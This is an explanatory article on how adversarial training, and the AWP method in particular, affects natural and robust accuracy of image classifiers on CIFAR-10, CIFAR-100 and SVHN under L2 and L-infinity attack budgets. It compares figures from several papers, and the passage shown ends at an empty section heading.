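# Natural and robust accuracy under L2 and L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

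## The two accuracies, the two attack budgets and the three datasets

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Small deliberate changes to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The best-established defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on these examples. It makes networks much harder to fool but usually somewhat worse at labelling ordinary pictures.

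How much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images depends partly on the limit placed on the attacker. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced AWP, a refinement of adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. When the limit was on the overall size of the change (the L2 norm), AWP raised accuracy on both attacked and unmodified images. When the limit was on the change to each pixel value (the L-infinity norm), AWP still raised accuracy on attacked images, but accuracy on unmodified images fell for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and rose for the house-number digits in SVHN. The paper suggests that the photographs may be more complicated than the digits, but the size of the two limits, their geometry, overfitting and the amount of training data could also explain the pattern.

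### Natural and robust accuracy

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example. Suppose a classifier correctly gives the label c to an image x, represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. For a given distance measure and radius ε, the threat model is the set of all valid images within distance ε of x. An adversarial example is any image in that set to which the classifier gives a label other than c. The definition doesn't consider how the image looks to a person, and instead uses a small ε as a proxy for the picture still showing the same thing.

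Natural accuracy, also called clean or standard accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image misclassified before the attack counts as wrong in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy. Attacks can miss perturbations within the budget that would cause errors, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

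### Two ways to measure a change

The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so papers write budgets as fractions of 255.

Suppose an image has three grey pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200 out of 255. One attacker shifts them to 108, 142 and 208. The largest change is 8, so the L-infinity norm of the change is 8/255, while the L2 norm is √(8² + 8² + 8²)/255, or about 13.9/255. Another attacker changes only the first pixel, from 100 to 200. Both norms of that change are 100/255.

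The usual budgets for small images are 8/255 in L-infinity and 128/255, about 0.5, in L2. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used this pair on all three datasets, and the AWP experiments followed their settings. In a three-pixel image, shifting every pixel by 8 stays within both budgets, while brightening one pixel by 100 stays within the L2 budget but far exceeds the L-infinity budget. The three-pixel example is a misleading guide to which budget is more generous, because a real image in these datasets has 3,072 values, and small changes to all of them add up to a large L2 distance.

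### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem nested inside another. With θ for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and S for the set of allowed changes δ, the goal is

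min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only the zero change.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, solves the inner problem approximately. It starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step that raises the loss, and then projects the result back into the budget if it has strayed outside. The form of the step follows the norm of the threat model. With step size α and projection Π,

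L-infinity: x ← Π( x + α · sign(g) )

L2: x ← Π( x + α · g / ‖g‖₂ )

Suppose the gradient at the three pixels is (6, −2, 3). Brightening the first pixel then raises the loss fastest, and darkening the second raises it slightly. The L-infinity step keeps only the signs, (+1, −1, +1), so with the AWP paper's step size for photographs, 2/255, the pixels move by (2, −2, 2)/255. It can ignore the magnitudes because each pixel may change by up to 8/255 regardless of how much the others change. The L2 step divides the gradient by its length, 7, and multiplies it by a step size of 15/255, so the pixels move by about (12.9, −4.3, 6.4)/255. The L2 attack limits the combined change across all pixels, so its step changes the most influential pixel the most.

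Projection also acts on each pixel separately under L-infinity and on the whole change under L2. Five L-infinity steps in a constant direction from the original image would shift each pixel by 10/255, and projection clips each shift to 8/255. Nine such L2 steps would give a change of length 135/255, and projection scales it by 128/135, keeping its direction. Both attacks also keep every brightness between 0 and 1.

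During training, PGD perturbs each batch of images (using ten steps in the AWP experiments), and an ordinary training step then updates the network on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem shows that this is a valid way to lower the nested objective when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for modern networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any gradient-based attack.

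### Why PGD and AutoAttack figures cannot share a column

That conjecture was right for many networks trained in the plain way but badly wrong for some other defences. Croce and Hein traced the failures to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing the raw outputs of one published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any of the network's labels, so the network had looked robust because PGD was failing.

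AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these maximises the cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled, targeting nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

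Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found that 48 had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. For the five CIFAR-10 models trained against L2 attacks, the drop ranged from 0.09 to 3.92 points, but five models are too few to show that L2 evaluations are more reliable in general.

Since the drop from PGD to AutoAttack accuracy varies between defences, no fixed correction converts one figure into the other, and the ranking of defences can change. In the AWP paper's CIFAR-10 results under the L-infinity budget, MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies, reached 58.56% under PGD-20 (PGD with 20 steps), against 56.10% for plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, MART fell to 51.10% and plain adversarial training to 52.60%. A table that compared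 MART's PGD figure with the AutoAttack figure for plain adversarial training would show MART almost six points ahead, although it is 1.5 points behind when both are tested with AutoAttack.

The choice of attack matters for the evidence on AWP, because AWP's comparison across datasets and norms uses PGD-20, while the main public leaderboard, which *RobustBench* (2021) describes, uses AutoAttack.

### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

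All three datasets consist of 32×32 pixel colour images. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values per image, so a given attack budget defines a region of the same shape and size around an image in every dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | Photographs of animals and vehicles |
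| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | Photographs of animals, plants, people, household objects, scenes and vehicles |
| SVHN | 10 | 73,257 | 26,032 | Digits cropped from photographs of house numbers |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while CIFAR-100 has only 500 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The CIFAR-100 classes are also more similar to each other. For example, beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale are separate classes within the aquatic mammals group.

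SVHN stands for Street View House Numbers. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues cut the digits out of Google Street View pictures. They also supplied 531,131 additional training digits, which are somewhat easier than the rest. The digits vary widely in font, colour, lighting and sharpness, and many crops contain parts of neighbouring digits at the sides, as Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* notes. Netzer and colleagues put human accuracy at 98.0%, but they considered it obvious that recognising digits is much simpler than recognising objects in general, partly because there are fewer classes. SVHN differs from CIFAR-100 in content, number of classes and number of examples per class. It has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 but roughly 1.5 times as many training images.

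### How TRADES divides the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the field its standard way of describing what a defence gains and loses. Natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the border where its label changes, so that an attacker can push them across. Every image that an attacker can turn into a mistake falls under exactly one of these headings, hence

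robust error = natural error + boundary error

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, had a natural accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under PGD-20 in L-infinity. Its natural error was therefore 12.7% and its robust error at least 54.2%, which leaves a boundary error of at least 41.5%. Most of the images it mislabelled under attack were ones it labelled correctly without the attack.

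Reducing one of the two parts can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into stripes of width ε, with labels that alternate between positive and negative. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so its robust error is lower even though its natural error is higher.

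Their training method, TRADES, puts a price on each part. It minimises the average of

CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the unmodified image and x′ is any image within the budget. CE, the cross-entropy, penalises a low probability for the correct label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities shift when the attacker changes the image. Plain adversarial training uses only perturbed images in its loss, whereas the first term of TRADES rewards natural accuracy directly, and the weight β sets how much stability under attack counts beside it. (Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ.)

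Raising β from 0.1 to 5 on a CIFAR-10 network lowered natural accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same change lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues thought this was probably because MNIST is an easier task, and the AWP paper later gave a similar explanation for SVHN. The MNIST experiment also used a different network and a different radius, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the images alone.

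### Better than plain adversarial training, worse than no defence

The claim that a defence "improves natural accuracy" can mean that it beats plain adversarial training or that it beats an undefended model, one trained only on unmodified images. Papers on new defences nearly always mean that it beats plain adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 show how much the two comparisons can differ. The four networks below share an architecture, and the attack used in training was L-infinity with a radius of 0.031, just under 8/255.

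| Model | Natural accuracy | Against plain adversarial training | Against the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.29% | +9.80 | 0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 85.49% | 0 | −9.80 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | +3.15 | −6.65 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | −0.57 | −10.37 |

With β at 1, TRADES gains about three points or loses almost seven, depending on the baseline. The three-point gain is measured against the 85.49% that Zhang and colleagues got from their own run of plain adversarial training. They also list the model that Mądry's group had published, at 87.30%, and TRADES leads that model by only 1.34 points.

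The AWP result is measured against plain adversarial training, which already lowers natural accuracy. A rise in natural accuracy under L2 therefore does not imply that AWP eliminates that loss, and a fall under L-infinity adds to it.

Most papers don't report the natural accuracy of a comparable undefended network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides it for adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard by pairing each with an undefended network of the same or a closely related architecture. On CIFAR-10, the robust models' natural accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 points for the L-infinity models and 3.50 points for the L2 models. About half of the pairings across the whole benchmark use a related architecture; with exact matches only, the CIFAR-10 gaps are 7.92 and 4.04 points.

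## Adversarial Weight Perturbation and the result to be explained

Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang introduced AWP in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (NeurIPS 2020). Researchers still use it as a baseline in 2026. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou et al., 2026) compares a new training method mainly with AWP, and *S2O* (Jin, Yi et al., 2026) tests its method both against AWP and added to it. *TASER* (2026) adds a smoothness penalty to TRADES and MART, with and without AWP. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) includes AWP in a benchmark of how well the confidence scores of robust models separate right answers from wrong ones. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026), a benchmark of whether AI systems can invent machine-learning methods, uses AWP combined with TRADES as one of five human-designed baselines in its adversarial training task.

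### The gap AWP was meant to close

Networks trained with plain adversarial training withstand attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones. Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity budget for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). At the end, its robust accuracy was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. They call this difference the robust generalisation gap. Ordinary training on unmodified images leaves a gap of less than ten points in natural accuracy.

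Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in how the loss changes with the weights. They moved the trained network a short way along a random direction in weight space and, at each point, measured the loss on new adversarial examples crafted for the shifted network. The region around the trained network is flat if the loss hardly rises and sharp if it rises steeply. Two earlier groups had run similar tests and found no clear link between flatness and robustness, but both had reused adversarial examples crafted for the original network. Those examples are weaker against the shifted network, so they understate its loss.

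With that change, a link appeared between the sharpness of the loss landscape around the weights and the gap between training and test robust accuracy. The landscape stayed flat until test robust accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then grew sharper as the gap widened. The same thing happened with other networks, on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, under L2 attacks, and with other learning-rate schedules. TRADES, MART and early stopping, which uses the network saved near the peak, all gave flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than training to the end.

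Flatness alone doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy on test images. Early stopping gave the flattest region of all the methods but not the highest test robust accuracy, because the network had reached only about 60% on its training images when training stopped. Wu and colleagues therefore wanted a method that kept the region flat through a full training run.

### One training step

Let ρ(θ) be the average adversarial loss at weights θ, which is what plain adversarial training minimises. AWP adds a penalty for sharpness, the rise in that loss when the weights shift by v:

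ρ(θ) + [ ρ(θ + v) − ρ(θ) ] = ρ(θ + v)

The two ρ(θ) terms cancel, so penalising sharpness comes to the same thing as training at the shifted weights. AWP chooses the shift that does the most damage, which puts a second maximisation inside the training problem:

min over θ of max over v of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

A limit γ controls the size of the shift in each layer l separately:

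‖v_l‖ ≤ γ · ‖θ_l‖

With γ at 0.01, each layer's weights can change by at most 1% of their norm. The limit is relative because the typical size of the weights differs between layers, and can differ without affecting the network's outputs. In a network with ReLU activations, for example, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged. A fixed limit would constrain the rescaled network differently from the original.

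For each batch of images, the default version of AWP then goes through four steps.

1. PGD crafts an adversarial example x′ from each image, taking ten steps against the current weights θ.
2. The gradient of the batch's average loss on these examples shows which way to move the weights to raise that loss. Each layer moves that way as far as its limit allows, which gives the shift v.
3. At the shifted weights θ + v, the training program computes the gradient of the loss again, on the same adversarial examples.
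4. It takes an ordinary downhill step using this second gradient, then subtracts v. With learning rate η, the new weights are (θ + v) − η · ∇L(θ + v) − v.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, 3 and 4, so its length is 5 and a γ of 0.01 allows a shift of length 0.05. If the first gradient is (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1, the shift is (0.03, −0.04) and the weights move to (3.03, 3.96). Suppose the gradient there is (0.9, −0.7). With a learning rate of 0.1, the downhill step leads to (2.94, 4.03), and subtracting the shift gives (2.91, 4.07). Plain adversarial training would have used the first gradient and arrived at (2.94, 4.08). The shift affects the update only because the gradient is taken at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Over many steps, this moves the network towards weights where the loss at such points isn't much higher.

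PGD changes each image separately to maximize the loss on that image, whereas all the images in a batch share one weight shift. The procedure solves the nested problem only approximately, because PGD crafts its examples before the weights move and doesn't update them afterwards. Wu and colleagues tried five and ten steps for the weight shift, and two and three rounds of alternating between images and weights, but neither change improved robust accuracy much.

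AWP adds little training time because PGD adversarial training already needs eleven gradient computations per batch, ten for the attack and one for the training step, and the weight perturbation adds only one more. Wu and colleagues report about 8% extra training time. Ye and colleagues, using a different network and newer hardware, measured 52.45 seconds per epoch with AWP and 44.20 with plain adversarial training, a 19% increase.

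The direction of the shift matters much more than its size. Random shifts flattened the region only when they were at least 60% as long as the weights, and even shifts as long as the weights flattened it only as much as AWP did with a γ of 0.005. Shifts that large kept the network from fitting its training images, and robust accuracy fell. AWP also lowered robust accuracy, on both training and test images, when γ was 0.02, although this gave the flattest region in the experiments.

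### The theoretical argument

One of the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published gave as its main concern the lack of theory linking flatness to a smaller gap. The final paper offers an argument from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a randomly perturbed model can do on new data than on its training data. If u is random noise added to the weights, in proportion to their size, then with high probability

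expected robust error on new images ≤ ρ(θ) + [ average over u of ρ(θ + u) − ρ(θ) ] + C

Here ρ counts errors instead of measuring a smooth loss, and C depends only on the number of training images, the relative size of the noise and the required confidence. The bracketed term is the average sharpness under random noise. An average can't exceed a maximum, so a method that limits the worst-case rise also limits this term.

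The argument is loose because the worst case is a poor guide to the average that appears in the bound. In the paper's experiments, random shifts barely raised the loss at sizes where AWP's shifts raised it sharply. The inequality also concerns only robust error, so it gives a reason to expect higher robust accuracy from AWP but no reason to expect natural accuracy to rise or fall.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, doubt that resistance to weight shifts is useful in itself. They varied AWP's shift from one eighth to eight times its usual size. Small shifts raised the peak robust accuracy somewhat and large ones lowered it considerably. They also let only some of the training images determine the shift. Images that the network classified with low loss were enough to prevent robust overfitting, while images with high loss didn't prevent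 it and lowered robust accuracy. They concluded that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting.

### The case study on three datasets and two norms

Wu and colleagues compared AWP with plain adversarial training on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under both budgets. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, tested it with PGD-20, and averaged five runs. The settings were the same for all three datasets, except that the L-infinity step size for PGD was 1/255 on SVHN and 2/255 on the other two. Each cell below gives the figure for plain adversarial training first, then the figure for AWP.

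| Dataset | Budget | Robust, best (%) | Robust, last (%) | Natural, best (%) | Natural, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity | 53.36 → 59.12 | 44.49 → 55.87 | 92.18 → 93.85 | 89.85 → 92.59 |
| SVHN | L2 | 66.87 → 72.57 | 65.03 → 67.73 | 93.69 → 95.95 | 93.25 → 95.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 52.79 → 55.39 | 44.44 → 54.73 | 85.57 → 82.00 | 84.56 → 81.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 69.15 → 72.69 | 65.93 → 72.08 | 89.57 → 90.18 | 88.96 → 89.71 |
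| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 27.22 → 30.71 | 20.82 → 30.28 | 56.33 → 54.19 | 54.61 → 54.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 41.33 → 45.60 | 35.27 → 44.66 | 62.65 → 65.07 | 60.50 → 64.40 |

Robust accuracy rises in all twelve comparisons, by 2.6 to 5.8 points at the best checkpoint and by up to 11.4 points at the last. Yu and colleagues reproduced all 24 robust accuracy figures in the table to within one point.

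At the best checkpoint, AWP raises natural accuracy under L2 by 2.26 points on SVHN, 0.61 on CIFAR-10 and 2.42 on CIFAR-100. Under L-infinity, AWP raises it by 1.67 points on SVHN but lowers it by 3.57 on CIFAR-10 and 2.14 on CIFAR-100.

Wu and colleagues discuss this briefly in two appendices. In the one with the full results, they say the losses on CIFAR may arise because "natural images (CIFAR) are more complicated than color digits (SVHN)", but they ran no experiment to check this. In the next, they attribute the L-infinity loss on CIFAR-10 to the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that Zhang and colleagues described. They say the L2 attack is easier, so many techniques reach similar natural accuracy under it.

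The two explanations cover different parts of the pattern. Image complexity could account for the difference between SVHN and CIFAR under L-infinity, but not for the difference between the norms, because CIFAR-10 contains the same photographs under both attacks. Explaining that difference also requires something about the attacks, such as a limit that hurts accuracy only when the images are hard and the budget is demanding. The case study leaves open whether CIFAR images are more complicated than SVHN images in a way that matters here.

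### How large the changes are

The smallest L2 gain is 0.61 points, on CIFAR-10. Across five runs the standard deviations were 0.09 for plain adversarial training and 0.31 for AWP, so the uncertainty in the difference is about 0.14 points, and chance variation between runs probably didn't produce the gain. It is still small, and although Wu and colleagues count it as an improvement in their first appendix, they describe the same two figures as similar in the second. CIFAR-100 provides stronger evidence for a gain under L2 on photographs, with natural accuracy rising by 2.42 points at the best checkpoint and 3.90 at the last.

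The loss of natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 under L-infinity, however, nearly disappears by the end of training. At the last checkpoint, AWP is only 0.22 points behind plain adversarial training, which is about the size of the variation between runs. AWP itself hardly changed between the two checkpoints. The gap shrank because the natural accuracy of plain adversarial training fell by 1.72 points. Its robust accuracy also fell, by 6.4 points.

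The largest loss of natural accuracy in the table is on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, and it is the only one that holds at both checkpoints. Its size at the best checkpoint depends on a baseline figure that other researchers haven't matched. In the table, the natural accuracy of plain adversarial training falls from 85.57% at the best checkpoint to 84.56% at the last. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022), with the same network, budget and training schedule, reports a rise from 82.11% to 84.72%. The two papers' figures are close at the last checkpoint but differ by almost 3.5 points at the best one, although each paper gives a standard deviation of less than half a point for that figure.

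Jin and colleagues trained the same network under the same budget and obtained 82.41% natural accuracy and 52.77% PGD-20 accuracy. That robust accuracy is almost identical to the 52.79% in the AWP table, so the two networks were probably at a similar stage of training. Against a baseline of 82.1% or 82.4%, AWP's natural accuracy of 82.00% would be 0.1 to 0.4 points lower instead of 3.57.

The result can't be explained by reading "best" in the natural-accuracy columns as the highest natural accuracy at any checkpoint, because for AWP on CIFAR-100 the last checkpoint has a higher natural accuracy (54.39%) than the "best" one (54.19%). The 85.57% figure may be a copying error, because the paper also reports it as the natural accuracy of AWP on CIFAR-10 with a larger network. The match could also be a coincidence, and the paper doesn't contain enough information to tell.

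The loss of natural accuracy at the last checkpoint is better supported. AWP trails plain adversarial training there by 3.45 points, and the baseline of 84.56% is close to the later measurement of 84.72%. However, plain adversarial training has badly overfitted by that point. Its robust accuracy is 44.44%, more than ten points below AWP's, so anyone who wanted a robust classifier would have kept an earlier checkpoint.

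Changing the baseline doesn't always shrink the effect. Jin and colleagues' plain adversarial training reached 58.02% natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 under L-infinity, which would widen AWP's loss there from 2.14 to 3.83 points. Under L2 their baselines would turn the gains into 1.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on CIFAR-100. With these substitutions natural accuracy still rises under L2 and falls under L-infinity on both sets of photographs, but the sizes change so much that CIFAR-10 goes from the larger L-infinity loss to the smaller. Figures from different papers also reflect differences in code and settings, so these are rough checks. (The SVHN baseline is doubtful for a reason of its own, connected with overfitting.)

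### Other training methods and larger networks

The case study applies AWP only to plain adversarial training, on one small network. Wu and colleagues also added it to five training methods on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, using WideResNets, which have many more channels per layer. Two of the five use additional data. Pre-training starts from a network already trained on other images, and RST (robust self-training) adds 500,000 unlabelled images after an ordinary classifier predicts their labels. The first figure in each cell is without AWP and the second is with it.

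| Training method | Natural accuracy (%) | Change | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07 → 85.57 | −0.50 | 56.10 → 58.14 | 52.60 → 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 → 85.36 | +0.71 | 56.33 → 59.27 | 53.08 → 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 → 84.43 | +0.26 | 58.56 → 60.68 | 51.10 → 54.23 |
| Pre-training | 87.89 → 88.33 | +0.44 | 57.37 → 61.40 | 54.92 → 57.39 |
| RST | 89.69 → 88.25 | −1.44 | 62.60 → 63.73 | 59.53 → 60.05 |

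AutoAttack confirms the gains in robust accuracy for all five methods, so they don't come from PGD failing. Natural accuracy rises for three and falls for two. The dataset and attack budget are the same in every row, so they can't by themselves explain this difference. Extra data can't either, since natural accuracy rises with pre-training and falls with RST.

Most of these changes are under one point, so it helps to compare them with other results. Three later papers give ten more comparisons under L-infinity. The radius is 8/255 except on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs from 100 classes, where it is 4/255.

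| Source | Dataset | Network | Training method | Natural accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | Plain | 86.52 → 85.67 | −0.85 |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | TRADES | 84.42 → 84.55 | +0.13 |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | RST | 89.88 → 88.01 | −1.87 |
| Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.89 → 82.30 | −0.59 |
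| Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | TRADES | 83.98 → 84.99 | +1.01 |
| Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | TRADES | 60.38 → 60.27 | −0.11 |
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-4 | Plain | 83.00 → 82.62 | −0.38 |
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | Plain | 85.74 → 86.13 | +0.39 |
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-4 | Plain | 53.69 → 53.96 | +0.27 |
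| Ye and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | WideResNet-28-4 | Plain | 75.86 → 73.02 | −2.84 |

Yu and colleagues find changes of the same sign as Wu and colleagues for all three methods they share, and the loss with RST is again the largest. On the two CIFAR datasets, five of the nine changes are losses and four are gains, and all nine are much smaller than the 3.57-point loss in the case study. Ye and colleagues' three CIFAR comparisons are the most direct check on plain adversarial training. They ran three seeds for each method and took natural accuracy from the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy. None of the three differences is larger than expected from the variation between seeds.

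Natural accuracy fell unusually far in their ImageNet-100 experiment, but AWP seems to have worked badly there altogether. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack also fell, from 44.81% to 43.21%, and the natural accuracy of the AWP networks varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.90 points. Training also used only two PGD steps instead of ten. On CIFAR, by contrast, AWP raises robust accuracy, whether natural accuracy rises or falls.

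None of these ten comparisons uses the L2 budget, so the only evidence for the gains in natural accuracy under L2 is the original five runs per dataset.

Network size may account for part of the disagreement. Three papers tested AWP with the same training method on a smaller and a larger network, and in each the change in natural accuracy was more favorable on the larger one. On CIFAR-10, the change went from −3.57 to −0.50 percentage points in Wu and colleagues' experiments, from −0.59 to +1.01 in Jin and colleagues', and from −0.38 to +0.39 in Ye and colleagues'. A larger network could have enough spare capacity to resist weight shifts without losing accuracy on unmodified images. However, three pairs are weak evidence for this, and the pair with the largest difference includes the doubtful 85.57% baseline.

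In the widest pair, the strength of AWP may also have changed along with the network. The description of the case study gives γ as 0.01, but the appendix that compares AWP with other regularisers gives it as 0.005 and lists identical CIFAR-10 results for AWP under both norms, including the standard deviations. If these are the same runs, as they appear to be, one of the values must be wrong. The WideResNet experiments used 0.005. If the case study used 0.01, the small network trained under a weight shift twice as large, which alone might have lowered its natural accuracy. The paper's tests of different γ values don't show whether it did, because they report only robust accuracy.

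## How much each budget lets an attacker change

The AWP case study tested only one radius in each norm, so its L2 and L-infinity results differ in both the size and the shape of the region the attacker can search. Either difference could explain why AWP raised natural accuracy on CIFAR under one norm and lowered it under the other. Experiments that train the same network at several radii help separate the two explanations. In these experiments, which used plain adversarial training rather than AWP, natural accuracy falls as the radius grows in both norms.

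### The arithmetic of the two budgets

The L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every one of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255. The L2 budget caps the sum of the squared changes at 128², counting in units of 1/255. A change of 8 uses up 8² of that sum, so the attacker can afford

128² / 8² = 256

changes of that size, enough for one value in twelve. Spread evenly over the whole image, the same budget changes each value by 128/√3072, or about 2.3/255.

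The changes within the L-infinity budget form a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and those within the L2 budget form a ball, though papers call both shapes balls. At a corner of the cube, every value has moved by the full 8/255, so the L2 length of the change is 8 × √3072 / 255, or about 1.74, which is √12 (about 3.5) times the L2 radius. Most other points in the cube are also far from its centre. If each value moves by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, the typical L2 length is 8 × √(3072/3) / 255 = 256/255, twice the L2 radius.

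However, part of the L2 ball lies outside the L-infinity cube. An L2 attacker can use the whole budget to change a single value by about 0.5, half the range from 0 to 1 and sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

| | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a single value | 8/255 | 128/255 |
| Largest change to all values equally | 8/255 | 2.3/255 |
| Values that can change by 8/255 at once | 3,072 | 256 |
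| Greatest L2 length of the change | 1.74 | 0.50 |

Which attacker can do more damage depends on how many values the network is sensitive to. Suppose that, near some image, k of the values affect the loss equally and the others don't affect it at all. The L-infinity attacker moves each of the k values by 8, for a total change of 8k. The L2 attacker moves each by 128/√k, for a total of 128√k. The totals are equal when k is 256. The L-infinity attacker raises the loss 3.5 times as much as the L2 attacker if all 3,072 values matter, but only a quarter as much if 16 do.

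In practice, the L-infinity budget is harder to withstand. Jin and colleagues trained one network against each attack and tested it against the same attack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 68.83% for L2 and 52.77% for L-infinity. The L2 networks also had higher natural accuracy, by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10, 6.2 on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on SVHN.

### Where the attacks end up

Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, measured the changes that PGD makes to CIFAR-10 images, with radii of about 0.03 in L-infinity and 0.8 in L2. The L-infinity attack's changes had an average L2 length of 1.40 against an undefended network. Against a network trained to resist L2 attacks, the average rose to 1.64, close to the 1.72 reached when every value changes by the full L-infinity budget. The L2 attack concentrated its changes,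 and its largest change to a single value averaged 0.075 (about 19/255) against an undefended network and 0.200 (about 51/255) against one trained to resist L-infinity attacks. An earlier version, *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019), reports that none of the images altered by the L2 attack stayed within the L-infinity budget.

Araujo and colleagues also proved that when a cube and a ball have the same volume, the fraction of their volume that overlaps shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. For CIFAR-sized images, they put this fraction below 10⁻⁵⁷⁸. The inequality in their proof gives a much weaker limit of about 10⁻¹³, which is still negligible. They conclude that a defence against one norm offers poor protection against the other.

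In their own accuracy figures, most of the protection from training under one norm carried over to the other, even though the two regions share almost no volume. Under the L2 attack, the undefended network got every image wrong, the one trained under L-infinity got 37% right, and the one trained under L2 got 52% right. Under the L-infinity attack, the network trained under L2 got 37% right and the one trained under L-infinity got 43%. The theorem describes changes picked at random, but an attacker looks for the most damaging ones, and some of those lie near the original image, which is at the centre of both regions. In the 2019 experiments, an attack searched for the shortest L2 change that would fool an undefended network, and for 70% of images the change it found was inside both regions.

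### Natural accuracy at several radii

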